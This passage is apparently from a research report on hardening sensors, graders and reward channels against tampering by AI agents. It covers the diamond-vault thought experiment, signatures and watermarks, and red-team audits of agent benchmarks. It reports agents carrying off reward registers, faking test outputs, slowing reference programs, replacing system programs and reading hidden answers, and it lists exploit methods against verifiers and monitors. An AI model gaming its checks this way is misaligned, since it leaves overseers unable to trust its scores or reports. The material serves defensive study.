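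A "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption changes so that the agent sees exactly the same readings. The agent has to behave the same way in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. A robot, for example, cannot know whether its reward reading in the shower is false and its reading for baking cakes is true, or the other way round. The agent therefore needs some outside guarantee about its sensors, however well it reasons.

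Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. They reject the milder-sounding assumption that every reading is close to the truth, because it is false in all their examples. The shower, for instance, gives the maximum reading when the true reward may be zero.

Even limited corruption can defeat ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. In some environments, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible even though at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. So can an agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward. With 100 risky states, either can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. Both fail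 because they learn a state's reward only by visiting that state, so they never receive evidence that contradicts a falsely high reading.

Their remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any use. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, it can get a report either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. No more than *q* of those reports can be false, so a majority vote gives the right answer, just as it does with more than 2*q* thermometers when *q* are false. The average regret of an agent that treats its readings as evidence then shrinks to zero.

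Fewer reports can be enough to establish the true rewards if the reports agree. In another example, there are only two states, at most one of them is corrupt, and the agent gets the same report about the rewards from both. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt.

Some kinds of feedback meet the condition more easily than others. An agent that infers people's wishes by watching them act learns mainly about states it could soon reach. Stories about human life can describe almost any state to an agent in almost any other, and a supervisor can give careful evaluations while the agent is back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues think an agent drawing on several such sources is likely to be the safest, but they warn that stories and evaluations can contain systematic errors, which their theorem does not cover well. A replica of the diamond in the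 vault would mislead observers in every position at once, so no small *q* would describe the corruption.

For agents that cannot cross-check this way, they analyse a version of Taylor's quantilizer. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. If *q* of *n* states are corrupt, setting δ to 1 − √(*q*/*n*) keeps average regret at or below 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

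Suppose 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, which makes δ about 0.968. If high rewards are common enough that at least 3.2 per cent of states have a reward of δ or more, then corrupt states make up at most about 3.2 per cent of the states the agent picks from. The agent therefore gets a true reward of 0.968 or more at least 96.8 per cent of the time, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94 and its regret is at most about 0.06.

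They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and there were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Softmax chooses more randomly but still favours actions with higher estimates.

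| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising did far better when there were several goals, but with only one goal it got very little reward at the threshold given by the theorem. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its average reward to 0.378. Results also varied widely between runs because the agent stays on whichever tile it happens to draw. Planners that pick at random among passing plans show the same pattern.

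These theorems treat corruption as fixed, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it. That case is central to sensor tampering, because the robot may break a working sensor as well as encounter a faulty one. Overseers therefore cannot assume *q* is small, and have to harden the sensors to keep it small.

### Sensors that do not count towards the score

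A *held-out sensor* is one whose readings are not used to score the AI's plans, so overseers can use them as a separate check. It can expose tampering even if it would be easy to fool, provided the planner gains nothing by fooling it.

In John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the predictor learns to forecast every sensor's readings, including those of the held-out sensors, but the planner scores plans using only the other sensors. Overseers then compare the two sets of forecasts for the chosen plan. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond but a held-out scale will show no weight, the forecasts indicate tampering, and the overseers learn this before the vault carries out the plan.

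Let *V* be the readings that count, here the camera's, and *H* the held-out readings, here the scale's. The planner looks for the actions that maximise the expected value of a score *u*(*V*), which does not depend on *H*. Fooling the scale as well as the camera therefore adds nothing to the score if *V* stays the same. If fooling the scale uses up anything that could have made fooling the camera more reliable, the plan that ignores the scale scores higher. For example, if the simpler plan fools the camera with 99 per cent probability and the more thorough one with 98.9 per cent, a maximising planner will choose the simpler plan, and the scale's reading will reveal the tampering. The argument is weaker for a planner that accepts any plan that passes, because it might happen to accept the thorough one.

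A plan can also fool the held-out sensor by accident. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes two identical cameras on the ceiling, one of them held out. A screen placed some distance below them to fool one camera will also fool the other. Another commenter adds that the problem gets worse as the number of scored cameras grows. The easiest way to fool one camera may affect only that camera, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid may be a counterfeit diamond, which also fools the held-out cameras. Hidden software tests have the same problem if they run in the same process as the visible ones, since ending that process early defeats both.

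The argument also assumes that nobody else, such as a thief, wants to deceive the overseers. Wentworth suggests that if the diamond has a tiny flaw the thief does not know about, the overseers can compare later pictures with earlier ones, which serve as held-out data. This fails if the thief put up a screen before the first picture, because there is no genuine reading to compare with. It also fails if the thief uses the real diamond to generate the false pictures. Wentworth has no solution for that case, though he expects one exists in principle. A thief who can run the predictor is an even harder problem, because he can see its forecast and do something else.

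Even without a thief, a held-out sensor becomes less trustworthy each time overseers act on what it shows. One commenter calls it a precaution that "can be used once", and Wentworth agrees. If overseers find a mismatch and adjust the system until the mismatch disappears, they may select a system that also fools the held-out sensor.

Another commenter replies that the evidence weakens gradually, especially if overseers respond to a failure by trying a completely different design. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 per cent of new designs fool every sensor. In a favourable project, 50 per cent of designs are honest and 49 per cent tamper in a way that the held-out sensor exposes. In an unfavourable project, only 1 per cent are honest and 98 per cent tamper detectably. Overseers initially think the two kinds of project are equally likely. If their first design passes the check,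 the chance that it has fooled every sensor is about 4 per cent. If a design passes only after five others have failed, the chance is about 29 per cent, and after ten failures it is about 49 per cent. Each failure makes it more likely that honest designs are rare, so a later pass is weaker evidence of honesty, even though the overseers never trained any design to pass.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers using held-out sensors for a different purpose, to help train the reporter (the extra output that answers questions about the diamond). People would look at the held-out readings before supplying the correct answers, so they might notice tampering that the main camera didn't show. But the reporter could learn to predict the readings of all the sensors and give the answer a person would reach after seeing them. It would then still call the diamond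 safe whenever a plan had fooled the whole set.

Secrecy might not prevent this. The AI could notice the extra sensors, or infer their likely positions from what the overseers had done before. If it was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could still predict what that sensor would show. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such a failure is possible and does not estimate how likely it is. Wentworth's version avoids this problem because it trains no reporter and only compares forecasts.

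### Asking about sensors that nobody built

Overseers could also predict what a sensor would have shown if they had installed it. They would install real sensors of random kinds in random places and train a model to forecast each sensor's reading from its description. They could then describe hundreds of imaginary sensors and check whether any forecast reading revealed tampering, which would be far cheaper than building them all.

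Alignment Research Center gives two reasons why asking a predictor about a newly described sensor might fail. First, every description in training matches a real sensor. A predictor that has an accurate model of the world may infer that the new sensor does not exist, and treat the description as a sign that something strange has happened to the data. Its forecast would then be about the strange event. Second, to give the intended answer, the predictor would have to work out what the sensor would show if it did exist, and training never required that kind of reasoning.

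The other problem arises even if the predictor answers as intended. Suppose the AI plans to search the vault and tamper with every sensor it finds. If the imaginary sensor had existed, the AI would have tampered with it too, so the correct forecast is the falsified reading. In a more extreme case, the AI covertly builds a swarm of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies. If someone cracked an egg, the machines would imitate the sound and produce a yolk. No sensor would reveal the difference, and later experiments could fail to reveal it for the same reason.

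### Which sensors to hold out

Holding out a sensor makes tampering easier, because the planner has one fewer sensor to fool. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale. If both count towards the score, a tampering plan has to fool both, and its chance of success may fall below that of the best honest plan. But if it succeeds, no sensor will reveal it. If overseers hold out the scale, a plan can score well by fooling only the camera, so the planner will probably tamper more often, but the scale will usually expose it.

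Holding out the scale therefore makes the most sense if overseers can compare forecasts and reject a plan before the vault carries it out. If they can check the scale only afterwards, they may learn about the theft when the diamond is gone. It may then be better to count the scale towards the score and hold out another sensor that differs from both.

The comments on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* include three practical suggestions. One is to hold out whole kinds of data that take separate work to fake, instead of a few cameras from a larger set. Another is to keep several layers in reserve and check each one only after the system has passed the previous one. A third is to add a secret mark to the camera's pictures, such as a scratch on the lens, that someone who had studied only the diamond would not know to reproduce.

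Overseers should also decide in advance what to do if a held-out sensor disagrees with the rest. One commenter argues that a team should never expect such a safeguard to trigger, and that if it does, the team should make a new plan with a better argument for its safety. If the team instead adjusts the existing system until the sensors agree, it should treat the held-out sensor as part of the score from then on and hold out a different one.

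## Protecting the path from the sensor to the record

Light from the vault enters the camera's lens, the camera turns it into numbers, a cable carries the numbers to a computer, a disk stores them, and a person or a program judges the recording. An AI that can change the picture at any of these points can get a good rating without protecting the diamond. Adding different kinds of sensors helps little if they all send their readings to one computer whose files the AI can rewrite.

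### Rewards the agent can pick up and carry

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers its reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind argue that this is often unrealistic, because outside the laboratory an agent acts in the same world that produces and stores its feedback. They built simulated rooms in which an agent collects apples and can learn its reward only by reading *registers*, physical objects whose positions encode numbers.

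The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the reward is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1. The system places the other block at position 1, and the agent reads 1. If the agent pushes that block to position 4, it reads 4, but the next update moves the block back to the correct position. If the agent instead drags the base block to −3, the system keeps placing the other block relative to the base's original position, so every later reward of 1 reads as 4.

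In one task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. A meter calculated the score correctly from the simulation's own data, so any false reading had to come from the registers. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around, because moving them changed its reading far more than apples did. Another agent chose each action to get the best immediate rating from a trained adviser. It collected apples until this brought it next to a register, and then picked the register up. An agent that imitated demonstrations left the registers alone, although it could have moved them. These qualitative observations come from one simple task, so they indicate how tampering with a record can arise but not how often.

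Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell an agent that tampers from one that merely fails to keep a register working. They measure corruption as the difference between the value the system wrote and the value the agent later read. Overseers of a real system can make the same comparison by keeping a second copy of each reading near the sensor, out of the AI's reach. This comparison will reveal changes further along the path, but it won't reveal that a reading was already false when it was copied, because both copies will match.

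The safest arrangement is to keep the agent away from the path altogether. Kumar and colleagues point out that robotics researchers often physically separate the robot's workspace from the computers that calculate its rewards, and they treat such isolation as a matter of computer security. Isolation is hardest when the agent needs the same equipment for its work. An AI that maintains a company's servers, for instance, may need permission to change the disks that hold its own logs, so overseers have to send a copy of the logs to a machine it does not maintain.

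### Signatures and sealed cameras

Nuclear inspectors have long had to rely on sensors inside buildings that someone else controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (2014), by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, says an inspector needs to know that surveillance footage came from the expected camera at the expected time and that nobody has modified it. A digital signature can establish the source and rule out modification. The camera holds a secret number, its private key. For each image, it computes a short fingerprint, or *hash*, that changes if even one pixel changes, and combines the hash with the key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public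 key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the private key.

If a camera signs each image, someone who controls the cable can delay or discard images but cannot alter them unnoticed. The signing has to happen next to the image sensor, because a computer at the other end of the cable would also sign altered images.

An attacker who opens the camera and copies the key can sign any picture, so safeguards cameras sit inside tamper-indicating enclosures, which show signs of any opening. Seals on doors and equipment work on the same principle. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes single-use metal seals, about 20,000 of which inspectors send back for examination each year. Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals on site by comparing a new image of each seal's unique signature with one from an earlier visit. A seal does not prevent a break-in, and it reveals one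 only when an inspector next checks it. That may be too late for an AI in training, which could have received thousands of false rewards by then.

Hardware can also respond to tampering immediately. A chip can keep the private key in memory that needs constant power, surround the memory with a mesh of fine wires, and cut the power if any wire breaks, which erases the key. The camera then can't sign any more images, and overseers can detect this remotely. But an attacker may find a way in without breaking a wire, so the protection depends on how well the chip detects intrusions.

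Some sensors cannot sign their data. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014) gives the example of highly radioactive rooms where the IAEA uses analogue cameras. In 2013 the agency began testing a chip that monitors the wiring in real time for changes that could reveal tampering. The chip protects the transmission but does not authenticate the picture.

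### Time stamps and append-only records

A valid signature does not show when the camera took the picture. A thief could send yesterday's signed footage, or delete the images that show him. If the camera numbers its images before signing them, a jump from image 4,017 to image 4,019 shows that one is missing. A signed time stamp exposes old footage, but only if the attacker cannot set the camera's clock. Baldwin and colleagues are similarly wary of relying on a clock in the scene, since its owner can make it show any time. A better test is for the overseer to send the camera a fresh random number and require it in the next signed image, because the camera cannot have signed that image before it received the number.

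Once readings arrive, they need to be stored in an *append-only* record, which people can add to but not rewrite. One way to build such a record is to include the previous entry's hash in each entry. If someone alters entry 600 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 601.

The attacker can repair the mismatch by recomputing every later entry, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. So the chain alone does not protect against an AI that controls the disk. It works if somebody else holds the latest hash. A hash is typically 32 bytes long, so the system can send one to an outside machine every minute, and any change to earlier entries will then produce a mismatch with the outside copy. An attacker can still alter entries from the last minute, and the scheme fails if an AI takes over every machine that holds a copy.

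### A secret inside the diamond

All these measures protect data only from the sensor onward. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, even a well-protected camera will sign an image of the photograph. Baldwin and colleagues point out that no signature can detect this kind of tampering. They suggest reducing the risk by placing each camera in view of another, much as Christiano and colleagues considered for the vault.

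A commenter on Christiano's post proposed extending the cryptography to the diamond itself. The diamond would contain a security tag powered by incoming light and holding a secret number. A laser would send questions into the room, and a high-speed camera would read the tag's answers. The answers would continuously show that the tag held the secret, without revealing it. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof* of identity.

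In one standard version, shown here with numbers far too small for real use, the tag's secret is 7. The overseers know only that 2 raised to the power of the secret leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

1. The tag picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The overseers send a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The tag multiplies the challenge by the secret, adds its random number, and sends the remainder on division by 11. Here 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, so it sends 3.
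4. The overseers check that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 8, so the tag passes.

The check works because 2¹¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by 23, so adding or subtracting 11 in the exponent doesn't change the remainder, and both sides leave the same remainder as 2²⁵. An impostor without the secret can prepare an opening message that works for only one challenge, so it has one chance in 11 of passing a round and about one in 161,000 of passing five. Replaying earlier answers does no better, because the challenges keep changing. Real systems use numbers so large that it is impractical to work out the secret from what the overseers know.

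To fool the camera, an attacker must either learn the secret or pass the challenges on to the real tag. According to the commenter, the AI could steal the diamond, take out the tag and extract its secret. It could also swap in a similar-looking stone with the tag inside, or connect the tag to whatever is faking the camera's picture. In each case it would have to finish between two frames, which are a thousandth of a second apart at 1,000 frames per second. The commenter considers this extremely hard but not physically impossible.

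But the time limit applies only to the switch. Once an attacker has connected the tag to a relay, the deception can continue as long as the answers arrive on time. If an answer may take a thousandth of a second, the tag could be up to 150 kilometres away, since light can make a round trip of about 300 kilometres in that time. Overseers could demand answers within 100 billionths of a second, which would keep the tag within 15 metres, but this would leave very little time for the calculation and would need a detector much faster than a camera.

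Christiano replied that cryptography helps a lot if an AI might intercept signals on their way into the data centre, but that the weak point is attaching the tag to the diamond. The proof shows only that the tag is there, and the overseers infer that the diamond is too. For example, a screen with a small hole could show a false picture of the room while letting the tag's light through. The thief could then cut the tag out of the diamond and leave the tag behind. Christiano saw a use for hardware that destroys its secret if it detects trouble. But that hardware needs its own sensors, and these have to recognise the theft.

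Itamar Curiel made a similar proposal in comments on an Alignment Research Center post that offered prizes for ideas about the vault. His chip sits on the diamond and constantly sends a signed, time-stamped signal, which the AI has to keep going. He suggests making the chip so fragile that the vibrations of a diamond cutter would break it. The chip then does not have to detect the cutting, because the cutting itself destroys the secret. But this does not protect against a thief who removes the chip gently. Curiel also suggests chips that certify other facts, such as the weight on the pedestal or that nothing has come within 10 centimetres of the diamond, though each of these is another sensor that someone might fool.

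Christiano thought it quite plausible that such methods could harden sensors even against wildly superhuman attackers, though he wanted a solution that did not rely on them entirely. The commenter was unsure whether the idea extends beyond the vault, and extending it seems to be the larger difficulty. Designers can easily say what to tag when the task is to keep one object in one place, but not when it is to run a company honestly or keep people healthy.

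### Recordings and random signals

In a *replay attack*, someone records genuine readings and later sends them in place of live ones. Baldwin and colleagues mention the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which guards watch a recording while thieves enter a casino vault. Control engineers worry about the same attack on industrial plants, because it can hide the effects of harmful commands.

One widely used countermeasure, a *physical watermark*, adds a random signal to the plant's controls. Engineers then check whether the plant responds as expected from its known behaviour (*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2022). In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019), Liu, Mo and colleagues extend the method to plants whose behaviour engineers have to learn while the plant is running.

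Suppose an overseer secretly raises or lowers the power of a tank's heater by 1 kilowatt each minute, choosing at random. Each change moves the next temperature reading up or down by half a degree and then wears off. Ordinary fluctuations of about 1 degree hide this effect in any single reading, so the overseer takes the difference between each reading and its forecast, reverses the sign if the power was lowered, and averages 100 of these differences. Live readings give an average of about 0.5 degrees, with a typical error of 0.1. Replayed readings reflect old changes unrelated to the new ones, so their average is about zero, with a typical error of 0.11. If the overseer raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.25, the test will catch about 99 per cent of replays and give a false alarm about 0.6 per cent of the time.

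A weaker signal disturbs the tank less, but detecting a replay takes longer. At half a kilowatt, a similarly reliable test takes about 400 minutes instead of 100. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) names two measures of a watermark: how often it detects replays and how much it degrades the plant's performance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes reducing this degradation by adding the signal only periodically. But a replay that starts between those periods will go unnoticed until the next one.

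Light can serve the same purpose for a camera. Baldwin and colleagues propose shining spots of light into the scene, varying their colour, brightness or position unpredictably, and checking that the camera's images show the same changes. They built a mock-up in which mirrors relayed the image of a toolbox to a camera about 2 metres away. A blue spot on the toolbox was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room. The mock-up shows that the signal can reach the camera, but the team had not yet automated its detection and reported no test against an attacker.

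A random light signal in the camera's view makes a prepared recording a poor option for an AI planner. If the light is randomly on or off in each of 20 frames, the recording has about one chance in a million of matching. A predictor that accounts for this check will therefore give a very low score to any plan that relies on a recording.

A fake can still score well if it reacts live. An AI that controls the lamp, or can read the signal sent to it, can add the right spots to a false picture. A photograph that covers both the lens and the lamp may show the spots without any calculation, because the lamp will light the photograph. The random numbers therefore have to come from a source the AI cannot read, and the light should affect the scene in ways that are hard to imitate, such as through shadows and reflections. The tank has the same weakness if the AI runs the heater, because the AI can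 see the extra kilowatt and work out what the thermometer should read.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

When a coding agent repairs a program, the program is the scene, the verifier is the sensor, and the score used in training is the record. If the agent and the verifier run on the same computer, the agent may be able to change the verifier, the score, and any data passed between them.

*Separate grading* runs the agent and the final tests in different *sandboxes*, which are isolated computing environments. When the agent finishes, the system stops everything running in its sandbox and copies out only the files specified in advance for the task, such as a single program file. It puts those files in a fresh sandbox with an original copy of the tests, runs the tests, and sends the score directly to the training process. If the agent rewrote its copy of the tests, altered the software they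 depend on, left a program running in the background or wrote a false results file, none of that carries over to the fresh sandbox.

Even with separate grading, the early-exit trick still works if the verifier loads the agent's file into its own process. The grader should therefore compare the program's outputs in a separate process and count a pass only if it has a result for every test. Allowing a whole folder into the verifier can also let the agent's code run there, because some testing tools automatically run any file with a particular name. Separate grading also doesn't prevent an agent from passing tests with memorised answers.

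Separating the agent from the judge is harder when the agent's job includes working on the judge's software. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs most of a trading firm, writes many of its programs and aims to increase net profit. The AI subtly changes the function that calculates the profit. Selling all the assets would expose the error, for instance if assets valued at $1 million fetched only $10, but doing that regularly would cost too much. An outside accountant could run the calculation instead, but many of the assets are hard to value, so the accountant might still depend on figures from the AI.

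Modern training produces so many scores that it is important to protect every one automatically. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for coding and reasoning that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 41 a second, far more than people could check. If one attempt in 100,000 earned a false pass, training on that scale would reward about 1,000 false passes.

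At that rate some graders will also crash for innocent reasons, and overseers must decide how to treat the missing scores. If they count a crash as a pass, they reward the agent for crashing the grader. If they discard the attempt, an agent that expects to fail can crash the grader to avoid the penalty. If they count the crash as a failure, they penalise honest work when a machine breaks down. A reasonable compromise is to run the same files again in a fresh sandbox and count a second crash as a failure, since random faults rarely repeat and files designed to crash the grader will usually do so again.

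## Red-teaming the sensors before relying on them

People who design sensors have trouble noticing what they have overlooked. *Red-teaming* means authorising someone to try to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses. In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano wants overseers to "do science and red-teaming" until they understand the principles by which someone could compromise the sensors. Overseers who understand those principles can anticipate attacks that nobody has tried yet, as well as guard against the faults already found.

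*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attacking agents found three ways to pass without doing so. They could install empty software packages with the right names, start a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replace the program that reports the resolutions. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would stop only the last attack. All three work because the verifier relies on reports from software that the agent controls. An overseer who recognises this can look for other checks with the same weakness, or test the display from outside.

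### Who attacks and what they know

Overseers should use both people and AI models as attackers. AI models can make thousands of attempts cheaply, and a model of the same generation as the planner will probably think of many of the same tricks. But people have devised some attacks that take creative leaps AI agents still miss, according to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*.

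The next choice is how much to tell the attacker. A *blind* attacker sees the task and its environment but not the verifier's code. A *hinted* attacker also gets descriptions of known attacks. A *verifier-aware* attacker can read the verifier's code but cannot change it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* compares these levels on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which AI agents do by typing commands to a computer. Each model attacked each task three times at each level. The table shows the share of attempts that earned a passing score by cheating, before anyone had improved the verifiers.

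| Attacking model | Blind | Hinted | Verifier-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

Testing only with a blind Gemini would have made these verifiers look far stronger than they were. The code more than tripled Gemini's success rate, but the hints did not raise it. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with the hints than with the code, so testing with both is worthwhile.

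The attacker in these tests sees the hints and the code, which an agent in training normally does not. This extra knowledge can make up for testers making far fewer attempts than the agent will. Suppose an agent without it finds a certain attack once in 100,000 attempts, and an agent that has read the code finds it once in 100. A test of 300 attempts then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing the attack if the agent hasn't read the code, and a 95 per cent chance if it has.

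In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the verifier compares their speed with that of a reference program. A verifier-aware attacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and recorded a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, blind attackers could in principle have found this exploit, but none did in 49 attempts at that task. Verifier-aware attackers used it successfully twice.

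The agent may also learn more than its overseers intended. Over millions of training attempts, it can work out from its scores how the verifier behaves, and a later model may be able to guess details that an earlier one had to read. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except its secret key, and the same caution makes sense for sensors.

The testing should still end with realistic attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* recommends ten rounds of attack and repair, with the attacker given the code for the first eight but not the last two. The final rounds then check that the repaired verifier resists the attacker it will face. Similarly, the vault's testers would get the building plans and camera positions at first, and the last team would know only what a thief could find out.

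### How many attempts, and what counts as success

Testers usually attack each task several times, and the success rate depends on whether they count attempts or tasks. In one blind test in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked 77 Terminal Bench tasks three times each. It passed in 39 per cent of attempts, and at least once on 56 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally vulnerable, three attempts with a 39 per cent chance of success would have beaten about 78 per cent of them. The successes were therefore concentrated on some tasks, and an average over all attempts understates how weak the verifiers for those tasks are.

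A passing score doesn't prove that an attack worked, because an agent that has been told to cheat may do the task properly anyway. Experimenters therefore often use another language model to read the record of each passing attempt and classify it as a hack or a legitimate solution. In the Terminal Bench tests just mentioned, the judge model classified 10 per cent of the passing attempts as legitimate.

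Some cases are hard to classify even with the full record. KernelBench's verifier measures speed on a continuous scale, so the experimenters had to decide which speed-ups were implausibly large. They set the threshold at 12 times instead of 10, because a few programs between those figures had gained speed by calculating less precisely, which was arguably legitimate. Overseers should settle such questions before the attack begins, or they will be tempted to explain away a successful attack.

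### The Terminal Wrench audit

The largest of these tests began when reviewers of a benchmark noticed that agents could get past more than 15 per cent of its verifiers without doing the task as intended. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) then collected 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, covering system administration, machine learning, software engineering and security. They added an instruction to each task to look for ways of passing without solving it as intended. The dataset's attacks come from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, none of which could see the verifiers' code.

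The first stage took more than 40,000 attempts, or about 22 per task. A language model sorted the attempts into serious exploits, minor hacks, honest solutions and failures, and 395 tasks had at least one apparent hack. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed that 331 tasks were exploitable after more attempts, automatic classification and some checking by hand.

The dataset contains 6,289 attacks on those 331 tasks. In 3,632 of them the agent earned a passing score by cheating, in 1,216 it solved the task honestly, and in 1,441 it failed. The 3,632 include minor hacks as well as serious exploits, according to the dataset's description, which *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reproduces.

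When told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 42 per cent of its attacks, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 2 per cent. Testing with Claude alone would have made the verifiers look harder to fool, partly because Claude so often solved the task honestly.

People also checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had found a hack, and agreed with it every time. If those 49 are typical, the judge could still be wrong about up to 6 per cent of such tasks. The check did not measure how many real hacks the judge mistook for honest work.

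That second kind of mistake could be common when the judge sees less of the record. In a separate experiment, Bercovich and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to tell hacked runs from honest ones, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. It caught 82 per cent of hacked runs when it could read everything the agents had written, but 44 per cent when it could see only their actions and the results.

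The dataset also sorts the successful attacks by type, and one run can belong to several types. The table leaves out the less common types and some that overlap heavily with those shown.

| Type of exploit | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests with a program that does no real work | 2,243 |
| Fabricating the expected output | 1,071 |
| Following the wording of the task but not its intent | 849 |
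| Reading the verifier's code or the answers | 529 |
| Replacing or altering system programs | 428 |
| Changing shared data by an indirect route | 322 |
| Manipulating timers, counters or scores | 236 |

The last three types are the clearest cases of tampering and together account for at most 27 per cent of the successful runs. Most of the others succeeded because the verifier checked too little, so protecting it from interference would not have stopped them.

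### Why the published counts differ

Bercovich and colleagues published their count in April 2026. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* gave a different count in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* gave a third in October. All three report the same 3,632 successful attacks.

| Publication date | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on Terminal Bench 2.0 |
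|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 331 of 1,860 (18%) | 14 of 89 |
| June 2026 | 323 of 1,968 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
| October 2026 | 409 of 1,860 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The total number of tasks differs because some tasks appear in more than one benchmark, and the figure of 1,968 includes 108 of them twice.

The rise from 323 exploitable tasks to 409 is harder to explain. The June and October counts both include 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, so the whole increase comes from the other four benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. The October description of the audit is otherwise almost the same as the June one, including the 49 tasks that people checked, and it gives no reason for the change.

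Duplicate tasks cannot explain the October figure of 409 exploitable tasks, because counting them twice in the April data gives only 348. The 3,632 attacks covered only 331 tasks, so they cannot show that 409 are exploitable. The October figure must come from additional attacks, a different way of counting tasks, or a mistake. The April and June figures of 14 and 13 out of 89 are better documented, so it would be unwise to quote 47 out of 89 as evidence that attackers had improved.

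These counts include only weaknesses that three particular models found without seeing the code. The newer Claude Opus 5, also attacking blind, cheated successfully within three attempts on 87 per cent of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks described earlier. Those tasks were a different selection, but the result suggests that many verifiers that survived the audit would not survive a stronger model.

### Weaknesses planted on purpose

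An audit like Terminal Wrench depends on a judge to recognise each hack. Experimenters can avoid needing a judge by planting weaknesses themselves and automatically recording when an agent uses one. In the puzzle games that Roth and colleagues built for *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a program records whenever the agent opens the hidden answer file.

The full test covers 12 models and 21 games, some of them against an opponent. Each model played five series of three games in each environment. On average, models exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8 per cent of series where one was available, read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5 per cent, and opened the hidden solution in 12.7 per cent. They altered the opponent's instructions in only 3.8 per cent. A low rate for one weakness did not reliably predict low rates for the others. GLM-5.1, for example, opened the hidden solution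 in 10 per cent of series but read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent.

In the same work, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the answer file, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. A test that stopped after the first game would have missed many of these cases.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) later applied the method to real computing work in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They placed the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder the agent could reach, and recorded any access to them. They ran five models with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

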